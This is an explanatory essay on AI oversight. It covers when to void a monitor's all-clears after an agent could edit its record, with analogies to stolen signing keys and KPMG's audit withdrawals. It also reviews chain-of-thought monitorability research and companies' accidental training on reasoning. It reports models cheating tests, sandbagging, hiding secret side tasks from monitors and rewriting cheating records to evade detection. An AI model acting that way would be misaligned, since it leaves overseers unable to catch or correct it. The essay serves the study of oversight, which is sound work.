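Three generals can't guarantee this if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the other lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander gave them different orders or the other lieutenant is lying. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell which happened. With a fourth general, the loyal lieutenants can compare what they heard and follow the majority. More generally, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport) showed that a system needs 3n + 1 processors to tolerate n faults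 of this kind, or 2n + 1 if the processors use digital signatures, which stop one processor from forging another's messages.

These formulas don't depend on how often a faulty part sends false messages. Designers assume that any message from it could be false, and they add enough sound parts for the system to work anyway. Reactor operators treat a weak pump in much the same way.

The guarantee holds only if the number of faulty parts stays below the limit. Even then, it ensures only that the non-faulty parts agree, not that they are right. If the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants can all obey the same bad order. Similarly, ten monitors can agree about an edited record and all be wrong about what the agent did.

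### Stolen keys

Computer security applies a categorical rule to stolen signing keys. A software company signs its updates with a private key, and customers' computers use a matching public key to check that an update is genuine. Someone who steals the private key can produce signatures that look exactly like the company's. The company asks the authority that vouched for the key to revoke it, without trying to estimate what share of signatures the thief forged. Computers that check for revocation then reject anything the thief signs with the key.

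Even after the key is revoked, customers may be able to keep trusting updates signed before the theft if an independent timestamping service recorded when the company signed them. The service has to be independent because a thief can put any date on a forgery.

The rule is easier to accept for keys than for monitors. A thief with the key can forge every signature, so the key no longer provides even partial control. A stolen key is also easy to replace, because a new one does the job just as well, although distributing it takes some effort. By contrast, a company that discards a monitor's reports may have to re-examine a week of work, and it may not have the staff.

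### KPMG and the withdrawn audits

Financial auditors face similar problems when they lose their independence. An auditor examines a company's accounts and reports on them to investors, who mostly can't check the accounts themselves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires auditors to be independent of the companies they audit. According to the SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020), they must be independent "in fact and in appearance", because investors get less from a report if they doubt that the auditor is independent.

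Scott London ran the accounting firm KPMG's audit practice in the Pacific Southwest and led the audits of the supplement company Herbalife and the shoe company Skechers. In 2010, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2013), he began passing confidential information about KPMG's clients to Bryan Shaw, a golfing friend whose jewellery business was struggling. Over the next two years Shaw traded on tips about five companies and made at least $1.27 million. London received about $50,000 in cash, jewellery and entertainment. Both men admitted what they had done.

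In early April 2013, London told KPMG that he was under investigation, and the firm dismissed him. On 8 April KPMG resigned as auditor of Herbalife and Skechers. It withdrew its reports on Herbalife's accounts for 2010, 2011 and 2012, and on Skechers' accounts for 2011 and 2012. Trading in both companies' shares stopped temporarily the next day.

KPMG had no reason to believe that there were problems with either company's financial reports, according to Newsday's *KPMG fires partner linked to insider trading* (2013). Herbalife (2013) announced that KPMG had resigned solely because of its impaired independence and had "no option but to withdraw" its audit reports. Herbalife's management and audit committee, the board members who supervise the audit, still considered the accounts reliable.

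Both companies then had to pay for new audits. Herbalife hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in May to re-audit all three years, which had cost it $7.3 million after tax by the end of September. In December Herbalife reported that PwC had finished, with no material changes to the accounts. The accounting firm BDO had completed its re-audit of Skechers in July, and Skechers (2013) reported no changes except an update about litigation.

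KPMG withdrew its reports on accounts that turned out to be sound. But investors could be confident of this only because other auditors had repeated the work, and the companies might never have paid for that if KPMG had not withdrawn its reports. Two clean re-audits are also too few to show how often a loss of independence distorts an audit.

London abused his access to his clients' information, but the SEC didn't allege that the clients had influenced his audits. An agent that can edit its own record compromises the monitor more seriously, much as a client would by rewriting the auditor's working papers. If KPMG's breach was serious enough to void its reports, the agent's ability to edit its record should be enough to void the monitor's.

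Even KPMG didn't treat all the work London might have influenced as invalid. London had managed KPMG's relationship with Deckers, another shoe company, and leaked its results, but Deckers was still a KPMG client when the SEC filed its complaint. KPMG also let Skechers keep using its report on the 2010 accounts. KPMG's *Consent of Independent Registered Public Accounting Firm* (2013) dates that report 1 March 2011, two weeks after Shaw, by the SEC's account, had traded on a tip from London about Skechers' 2010 results. The consent doesn't explain why KPMG treated 2010 differently. Even with a categorical rule, someone has to decide when a breach began and which reports it affected.

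### The case for a fixed rule

KPMG could have argued that London's leaks had no effect on his audits, and it might have been right. The case for a fixed rule is that firms shouldn't make this argument about themselves. An auditor assessing its own breach usually wants to keep the client, and an AI developer usually wants to keep the agent working. Even if they are honest, they may give too much weight to evidence that the breach was harmless.

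In a speech for the SEC, Cook (1950) argued that the most dangerous influences on an accountant's judgement are those the accountant doesn't notice, and that the main purpose of independence rules is to protect the public from this unconscious bias. With a fixed rule, people only need to detect the relationship that might cause the bias, not the bias itself.

In 2000 the SEC rejected a softer standard for cases in which a client employs someone who used to work for its auditor. Under that standard, the auditor would have remained independent if it had taken steps that effectively removed the risk. *Letter Concerning PCAOB Staff Guidance* (Roper, Rees and colleagues, 2019) quotes the SEC's preference for "consistent and uniform rules" over the auditor's assessment of its own self-interest. The SEC added that, in its experience, safeguards and quality controls alone didn't ensure compliance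 with even the most basic independence rules.

AI developers have the same conflict of interest when they judge their own systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers warned that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a safety case that a developer writes about its own system. They recommended that a safety case specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it. Writing this down in advance makes it harder for the developer to decide after a breach that the breach didn't count.

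The reviewers also described how a model could weaken a company's safety infrastructure in ways that a later model could exploit. An engineer who judges a breach by the harm it caused that week would miss this kind of damage.

### Breaches that auditors may survive

But audit regulators don't treat every breach the same way. Under the SEC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), one person's breach doesn't impair the whole firm's independence if the person didn't know about the circumstances that caused it, the firm corrected it as promptly as possible after discovering it, and the firm has a quality control system that gives reasonable assurance of independence. London would have failed the first condition, because he knew what he was doing.

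The SEC extended this tolerance to mergers in 2020. Suppose an auditor provides consulting services to a company that one of its audit clients then buys. The services were legitimate before the purchase but now breach independence. The SEC lets the auditor keep the audit if it ends the services promptly, no later than six months after the merger, and already had procedures for spotting such problems. One critic thought "as promptly as possible" was open to abuse and suggested a fixed limit, such as three months from the merger's announcement. Another feared that six months would become the norm.

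A fixed rule can also include an exception for small breaches. The SEC lets audit staff owe a client up to $10,000 in consumer loans if their payments are up to date. It chose that amount in advance, so an auditor who owes $15,000 can't argue that his debt is harmless.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US public companies, leaves more to judgement. Cooley PubCo's *PCAOB staff guidance on audit committee communications regarding independence violations* (2019) explains how an audit may continue after a violation. The audit firm must conclude that it can still judge impartially and that a reasonable investor would agree. The client's audit committee must then make its own evaluation. If there were several violations, the firm must consider them both individually and together. None of this "cures" the violation, and the SEC may still find the company's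 accounts deficient.

Roper and colleagues, writing for investor and labour groups, asked the SEC to have this guidance withdrawn. They argued that the audit firm and the company's board both have strong incentives to avoid disclosing violations, and that investors would still receive a report with "independent" in its title. An AI company that lets the team running an agent decide whether a breach matters would face a similar objection.

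Fixed rules can also miss real breaches, because no list of forbidden relationships is complete. According to Mondaq, the SEC's chief accountant warned in 2022 that independence isn't a "checklist compliance exercise", since an auditor can lose it through circumstances not on the list. The kinds of access an agent might gain to its monitor are at least as hard to list in advance.

Auditing's tolerance for inadvertent breaches doesn't carry over well to AI. A conflict of interest can't bias an accountant's judgement if he doesn't know about it, so his ignorance is evidence that the audit was sound. A developer's ignorance of a wrong setting isn't similarly reassuring, because the agent can still use the access it grants.

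### Which reports to void and which to discount

The arithmetic supports disregarding an all-clear when the agent could have selectively suppressed alarms and no evidence outside its control puts a limit on how often it did. This applies when the agent has write access to the monitor's record, instructions or alarm threshold. It may also apply when the agent was trained on the monitor's verdicts.

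Voiding an all-clear means going back to the 1% risk that the company would have assumed without a report, not assuming that the batch was harmful. A wrong setting that merely made tampering possible isn't evidence of harmful behaviour, but actual tampering is, so 1% is too low if staff find that the agent removed incriminating entries.

Outside evidence can limit how much a breach invalidates. Suppose a storage server that the agent couldn't reach shows changes to only 12 of the week's 403 records. The company should void any all-clears for those 12 and trust the others as much as before. Discounting all 403 by 3% would leave too much trust in the altered records and too little in the sound ones. Similarly, when a signing key is stolen, timestamps from before the theft separate good signatures from doubtful ones.

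Discounting the monitor's reports makes more sense when the agent's influence has a limit that people can test. Suppose the agent could read the monitor's instructions but couldn't change them, the record or the reports. The company can let testers read the same instructions, ask them to hide harmful work in staged batches, and measure how much the monitor misses. If the testers raise the miss rate from 10% to 30%, an all-clear leaves a risk of about 0.32%, which may be acceptable for low-stakes work. But this estimate would be too low if the agent is better than the testers at hiding harmful work.

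The acceptable risk also depends on how much damage an agent could do. An agent that reformats documents can probably run at a risk of 0.32% per batch, but one that can move customers' money probably can't. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012, without any deception, after a single faulty software update sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

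The company with the wrong setting has no outside evidence yet, and its agent could edit the record all week, so it should void the 400 all-clears and have someone read the three alarms. If harmful batches usually make up 1% of the total, the company should expect about four among those 400. An intact monitor with a 10% miss rate would have left fewer than one.

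## Does oversight of AI weaken gradually or suddenly?

Whether a company can safely discount a monitor's reports depends partly on whether monitors tend to weaken gradually or suddenly. Last month's measurement of a monitor's miss rate is still roughly right if small changes in the agent or its circumstances change that rate only slightly, but it is of little use if a modest change can take the rate from 10% to 90%. Researchers have tested this mostly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

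### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It depends on both models, since a monitor can fail because it is weak or because the other model's reasoning leaves out what matters. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, one model does a task and a monitor has to work out something about what it did. There are three types:

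- In an *intervention* test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
- In a *process* test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an *outcome-property* test, researchers can check some property of the result for themselves, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

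OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as a simple product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score equals (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate). A monitor with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

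Two very different monitors can have the same score. One that misses 10% of harmful events and flags 50% of harmless ones scores 0.45, and so does one that misses 50% of harmful events and flags 10% of harmless ones. The first wastes reviewers' time on false alarms, while the second lets through half of the harmful events. A company that sees its monitor's score fall therefore needs to know which of the two rates changed.

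Intervention tests need an extra step, because a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running each problem 30 times with a change, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% without. The hint accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points, or two thirds of the hinted answers. The score takes this ratio into account because a monitor can't detect the hint's influence in runs where it had none.

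### Evidence for gradual change

OpenAI's first results mostly suggested that monitorability changes gradually. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and outputs. During two large runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might still reduce it.

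To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied more than a hundredfold. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes extra compute and slightly reduces capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

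In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the test data, leaving out some tests that used private or restricted material. Other researchers have since used the tests in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which compared Google's Gemma with a version that generates text by a different method, diffusion, and found similar monitorability. The diffusion model still wrote successive blocks of text in order, so the change of method was only partial.

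Guan and colleagues also found that one apparent collapse in monitorability was an error. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the monitorability score dropped late in a reinforcement learning run, but by then the model had almost stopped responding to the intervention meant to make it underperform. Many of the answers the test counted as deliberate mistakes were ordinary ones, so there was no intent for the monitor to detect.

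The researchers now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an intervention had an effect and the rest to calculate the score, so that a lucky result can't both qualify a problem for the test and inflate its measured effect. With this method, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to report a score. This will become more common as models behave better, because they will provide fewer examples of misbehaviour to test a monitor on.

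### When the overseen system is more capable

A monitor can also weaken because the system it watches has become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having language models play games against each other. One model, the "Guard", tries to catch or stop another, called "Houdini". Each model has a separate Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. If Houdini's rating is *d* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

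1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. Its chance falls to 24% at a deficit of 200 points, 9% at 400, and 1% at 800. Oversight can therefore become unusable without a sudden drop, since a Guard that wins 9% of the time isn't much of a safeguard.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. They proposed that models below some level of general ability, *g*₁, all play equally badly. Above it, skill rises in a straight line:

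game rating = lowest rating + α × (*g* − *g*₁)

Here *g* is the model's general ability and α is how many game points it gains per point of general ability. At a second threshold, *g*₂, the model plays as well as the game allows and the line flattens again. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game with a known best strategy.

This curve allows abrupt changes in practice. Suppose Houdini and the Guard are evenly matched, and a developer replaces Houdini with a model that is 100 points better in general ability. If α is 2, Houdini gains 200 game points and the Guard's success rate drops from 50% to 24%. The same upgrade would have had no effect below the first threshold. A developer could therefore make several harmless upgrades before one that roughly halves the Guard's success rate.

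Engels and colleagues then studied four games that resemble real oversight more closely:

| Game | The Guard's task | Who benefits from greater general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Mainly the Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both, Houdini more | 10.0% |
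| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Mainly the Guard | 9.4% |

The 51.7% result makes Debate look like the safest game, though it is barely better than chance because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable Houdinis.

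The success rates in the table already assume a favourable arrangement, in which the Guard can oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance of success each give a 49% chance overall.

The figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the fitted lines continued to a gap of 400 without levelling off. The Houdinis were adversarial only because their prompts told them to be. More importantly, they could try to fool the Guard but couldn't edit its instructions or its verdict. The experiment therefore supports gradual decline when a monitor is less capable than the model it oversees but still intact, and doesn't test what happens when the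 monitor is compromised.

### How well models can control their reasoning

The reliability of a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought depends partly on how well the model can shape that reasoning, an ability OpenAI calls *controllability*. To measure it, researchers give a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words, and count how often the model follows the instruction in its reasoning. OpenAI's set of more than 13,000 such tasks uses existing tests of knowledge, tool use and programming.

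In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 models followed instructions about how to reason between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, which was reassuringly low. Their reasoning often mentioned that they were breaking the instruction, but they kept breaking it. Larger models complied more often, but compliance fell with longer reasoning and more training. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk yet, and began reporting it for new models as an early warning.

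Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported much higher scores. Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released. The card's appendix also covers GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's family.

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction | Odds of following it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 0.19 |
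| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.56 |

These four scores are comparable with each other but not with the range from March, because they cover only reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, on three sets of questions rather than the full suite's five. Length makes a large difference. In its earlier system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave Sol only 1.3% for reasoning of about 5,000 tokens, across all five sets but without one type of instruction. Sol's 16.1% therefore doesn't show that it narrowly beat the best model from March.

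The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own controllability test. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction in 48% of samples and Astra in 93%. These rates differ from OpenAI's, but both tests show a large increase from Sol to Astra.

Whether the increase was sudden depends on the measure. In percentage points, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14 over GPT-5.5, and Astra gained another 45, which looks like a sudden jump. But the odds in the last column (successes divided by failures) rose about elevenfold in the first step and eightfold in the second. On that scale, which Elo ratings also use, the first step was slightly larger. Steady improvement in a model's underlying ability can look slow at first and then sudden when researchers report it as a percentage.

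Three successive models are too few to establish a steady trend, and the figure for GPT-6 Sol shows that controllability doesn't rise with every generation. The effect of training also changed direction. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas the March results suggested it would fall. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that the company did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly.

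Controllability is also only a proxy for what a monitor would miss. A model that can write in lowercase on request may still reveal its plans. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that their relationship depended on the instruction and the monitorability test.

### What monitors missed in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also tested monitors on Astra directly, without trying to make it hide anything. Monitors that read only its reasoning did worse than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning or almost none. When Astra's reasoning was longer, the gap mostly closed, though it remained in two of the environments. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

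Oversight weakened far more abruptly when researchers told the models to avoid detection. In one test, they asked Astra and Sol to deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate failures but less than 11% of Astra's.

A change like this would be nearly as bad for the company's monitor as a breach. If 1% of batches are harmful, and the monitor misses 89% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a batch it clears still has a 0.94% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for a batch with no report. The all-clears would be almost worthless even though nobody had tampered with the monitor or its records, because the company had replaced the agent with one that could hide its intentions better, assuming that it tried to.

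Other tests showed no such collapse. When researchers told Astra to attack a decoy target, a monitor with access to its actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack. Astra also failed to hide its work on difficult maths problems that it could solve only with written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't need such reasoning.

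That limit may not hold for long. AISI estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, however. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also showed that a monitor can miss what influenced a model's answer even when the model needed its written reasoning to reach that answer.

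Lower monitorability also makes apparent improvements in behaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI identified these actions by examining the models' reasoning. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than half its rate for Sol, the count could have dropped this much without any improvement in behaviour. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better on tests that checked its actions rather than its reasoning. When not instructed to attack, Astra never attacked the decoy target, while Sol did so in 55% of cases.

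### What testing only at release can miss

An operator can catch a jump like Astra's only by testing each new model before relying on the monitor. The old miss rate applied to a particular agent and monitor, so replacing the agent makes it out of date even if the monitor hasn't changed.

A smooth trend would also let the operator plan ahead. If each release raised the miss rate by about three percentage points, an operator with a current rate of 10% and a limit of 20% could expect to stay within the limit for three more releases. If the rate can jump, even the next release might exceed the limit, so the operator needs a fallback ready before each upgrade, such as keeping the old agent in service.

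What customers see as a jump between releases may look gradual to the developer. OpenAI could watch Astra's controllability rise by testing versions saved during training, while customers saw only the finished model. If developers published these intermediate results, customers would have more warning and could better judge whether the trend was likely to continue in the next release.

Operators can also choose tests that reveal changes earlier. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, controllability rose only from 0.4% to 1.3% on reasoning of about 5,000 tokens, but from 1.7% to 16.1% on shorter reasoning. An operator who looked only at the longer reasoning would probably have missed this warning, which came one release before Astra.

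Some changes happen between releases. If a company reduces its agent's reasoning effort to save money, the monitor may have less to read. The monitor may also miss more if someone tells the agent about it. When researchers told Astra about a monitor that read only its reasoning, the monitor caught substantially fewer of its attacks on the decoy, even though nobody had told Astra to hide them. Telling Astra about the monitor made little difference, however, in the test with dangerous-knowledge questions.

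Customers may not receive the reasoning at all. AISI found that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing when it ran long simulated cyber tasks through OpenAI's API. A monitor that had performed well on complete summaries at release would have had little to examine.

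## What happened when developers accidentally trained on the reasoning they monitor?

A developer can also weaken a monitor while training the model that the monitor will later watch. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times and a grader scores the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in its high-scoring attempts. The grader may be a simple program that checks the result, or another language model that reads a record of the attempt. If that record includes the chain of thought, the score can depend on what the model wrote there.

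If training penalises written plans to cheat, a model can raise its score either by not cheating or by not writing the plans down. Suppose an agent cheats on 20 of every 100 tasks and states its plan in 18 of them, so a monitor that reads its reasoning flags those 18. After the training, the agent cheats on 10 tasks and states its plan in one. Flags fall by 94% but cheating falls by only half, and the monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 90%.

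For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both try to prevent graders from seeing the reasoning. In 2026, both disclosed that they had failed to do so. These incidents are the closest so far to a real test of the two positions, because each company found that it might have compromised its own monitors and had to decide whether to keep relying on them.

### The experiment behind the rule

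The best-known evidence that models respond this way comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Bowen Baker and colleagues gave a reasoning model partly written software and asked it to make all the tests pass. The model could earn its reward by writing working code or by defeating the tests, and during training it found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all the environments. The monitor, an older model called GPT-4o, caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, because the reasoning model often wrote explicitly that it was going to cheat.

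The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the model's reasoning, and compared this model with one trained without the penalty. The penalised model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the model reasoned about possible bugs without mentioning cheating, then cheated.

Accidentally training on the reasoning is likely to do less damage than this experiment did. The experiment penalized exactly what the monitor was looking for, whereas a grader that receives the reasoning by accident may ignore it. The monitor in this part of the experiment also couldn't see the model's actions, and OpenAI notes that the model could hide its cheating this way only because of that restriction.

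OpenAI found that light pressure on reasoning sometimes produced more capable and better-behaved models. But developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore advised against strong pressure and urged extreme caution with light pressure. Developers who want to show users a tidier version of the reasoning can have a separate model summarise it.

Four months later, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the ability to monitor reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the opportunity is fragile because models currently reason in ordinary language, but developers could lose this by changing the rewards in reinforcement learning or by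 adopting designs in which the model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Unlike a switch to a new design, a change to the rewards can result from a programming mistake rather than a deliberate decision.

### What the companies disclosed

In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 to state that it was still not training on the chain of thought. Four months later, in a risk update for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task). The error affected tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score responses by how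 much people would probably like them. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentages for them.

Anthropic published revised estimates in August, which the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes:

| Model | Share of episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
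| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are lower bounds. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all sources of leakage, and then found more. The figure for Mythos Preview may be lower than in April because the new estimates count only the exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on.

OpenAI found its own cases when it built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and ran it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes and assesses the findings. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, saw a draft of OpenAI's account before publication, and OpenAI revised it in response to Redwood's main criticisms. During part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, a language model read their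 reasoning and scored them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this grader scored 1.5% of the episodes. The review also gives 8% for all three Claude models in Anthropic's April disclosure, far above Anthropic's later estimate for Opus 4.6.

As far as the published accounts show, the reasoning reached graders but not the monitors that staff use to catch misbehaviour. This is a weaker breach than the one in the 2025 experiment, but it can still do damage. If a grader gives lower scores for a certain kind of statement, training can remove such statements from the reasoning that the monitor later reads. Access does no damage if the grader's scores don't depend on the reasoning.

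### Evidence that OpenAI's models changed little

OpenAI therefore tested whether access to the reasoning had affected the grader's scores by comparing a grader that could read it with one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions were worded slightly differently, so access had no more measurable effect than rewording the instructions.

The second piece of evidence was that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. There could still have been some damage if the score would otherwise have risen, so OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

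OpenAI also deliberately rewarded models for certain properties of their reasoning, such as sounding more confident, to see how much pressure it took to change those properties, but the amounts it tried weren't enough. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, so the accidental pressure was probably too weak to change properties like these.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It considers the evidence moderately strong, because a large effect on monitorability was plausible beforehand and would have shown up in these tests. It estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the added worry about deploying the affected models that the news caused. For example, if the news had raised someone's estimate of a serious problem from 5% to 15%, the evidence should lower it to about 7%.

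### Rare statements that the tests could miss

The remaining worry is that training could remove statements a model rarely makes. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scores. The grader lowers the model's score in those episodes but otherwise ignores the reasoning. Over time the model stops mentioning the goal, though it may still have it.

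Out of a million training episodes, the affected grader would have scored 15,000 (1.5%), and 15 of those (0.1%) would have contained the statement, which is 1.5 in 100,000 overall. The review gives a figure ten times larger, and Redwood relies on it when it suggests that even this small fraction could exceed the amount of training in almost any published research on the subject. The correct figure weakens that argument somewhat, but the amount could still be large in absolute terms. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, it would be 150 million tokens.

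None of OpenAI's tests would reliably detect this. Redwood thinks that two differently worded graders might disagree on 3% of episodes anyway, so the comparison couldn't rule out an effect on 1% of them, let alone 0.1%. The monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning would be unchanged. The experiments on pressure studied other properties, such as sounding confident, and a model might learn to drop a rare statement at a quite different speed.

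OpenAI could search for the statements. If they appeared in 0.1% of episodes early in training, a search of a few thousand episodes would probably find one. Redwood accepts that OpenAI's staff, or the models that scan its training records, may have read enough to rule out this example. OpenAI told Redwood that it considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share its reasons. Statements that appeared once in a million episodes would be much harder to rule out, because the search would have to cover millions.

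Redwood also proposes a better measure of the pressure, which is the average change in reward caused by access to the reasoning, divided by how much rewards normally vary. If rewards typically vary by 2 points and access shifts them by 0.02, the ratio is 1%. If pressure scales in proportion to this ratio, as Redwood assumes, training on a million such episodes would change the reasoning about as much as training on 10,000 in which the reward depended only on the reasoning. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but thinks the companies' own training teams probably know much more.

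Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the grading taught the models to suppress statements of this kind. Even if it did, Redwood expects the reasoning to reveal most attempts to do something damaging. The main loss would be early evidence that a model had bad goals. Finding nothing worrying in the reasoning would therefore keep most of its value as evidence that a particular action was safe, but would no longer be much evidence that the model had no bad goals.

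How convincing OpenAI's case is depends on how much readers trust the company. Redwood considers the case very reasonable if the undisclosed facts favour OpenAI, and somewhat weaker if readers ignore every claim OpenAI makes without showing evidence. If readers assume that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure them, Redwood finds the case "absolutely not convincing". OpenAI has a conflict of interest, like an auditor judging its own breach, but it reduced the problem by inviting outside criticism before publishing.

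### Signs of damage in Mythos Preview

The evidence about Anthropic's models is less reassuring. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task, and measures how often the model completes the secret one without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models succeeded about 0% of the time when they reasoned at length. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. The company said it didn't know how much the exposed episodes had affected the model's reasoning.

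Other tests showed no clear decline. On a second test of secret side tasks, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation. Paraphrasing its reasoning on maths problems didn't reduce its performance, so it wasn't hiding a code in the wording. Anthropic still had "moderate confidence" that its monitoring would be reliable in most situations.

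By August Anthropic seems to have become more pessimistic. The commentator thezvi paraphrases the company as believing that the leak had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, though it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena result can't establish the cause by itself, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than earlier models, which could have made it better at hiding side tasks even without the leak. Retraining the model without the exposed episodes, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Instant, would help separate the two explanations.

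The 3.8% isn't a miss rate either, because an attempt also counts as a failure if the model doesn't complete the secret task. If the model completed the task in 10% of attempts, for instance, a 3.8% success rate would mean the monitor missed 38% of the completed ones.

Another of Anthropic's tests suggests why a training mistake would be worse if it used the monitor itself as a grader. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of known cheating so that its training monitor would be less likely to detect them. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough for Anthropic to rate it as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the kinds of cheating were flagged less often than that. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models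 against the monitor. But reinforcement learning also consists of many attempts with feedback, so such a mistake could create similar conditions.

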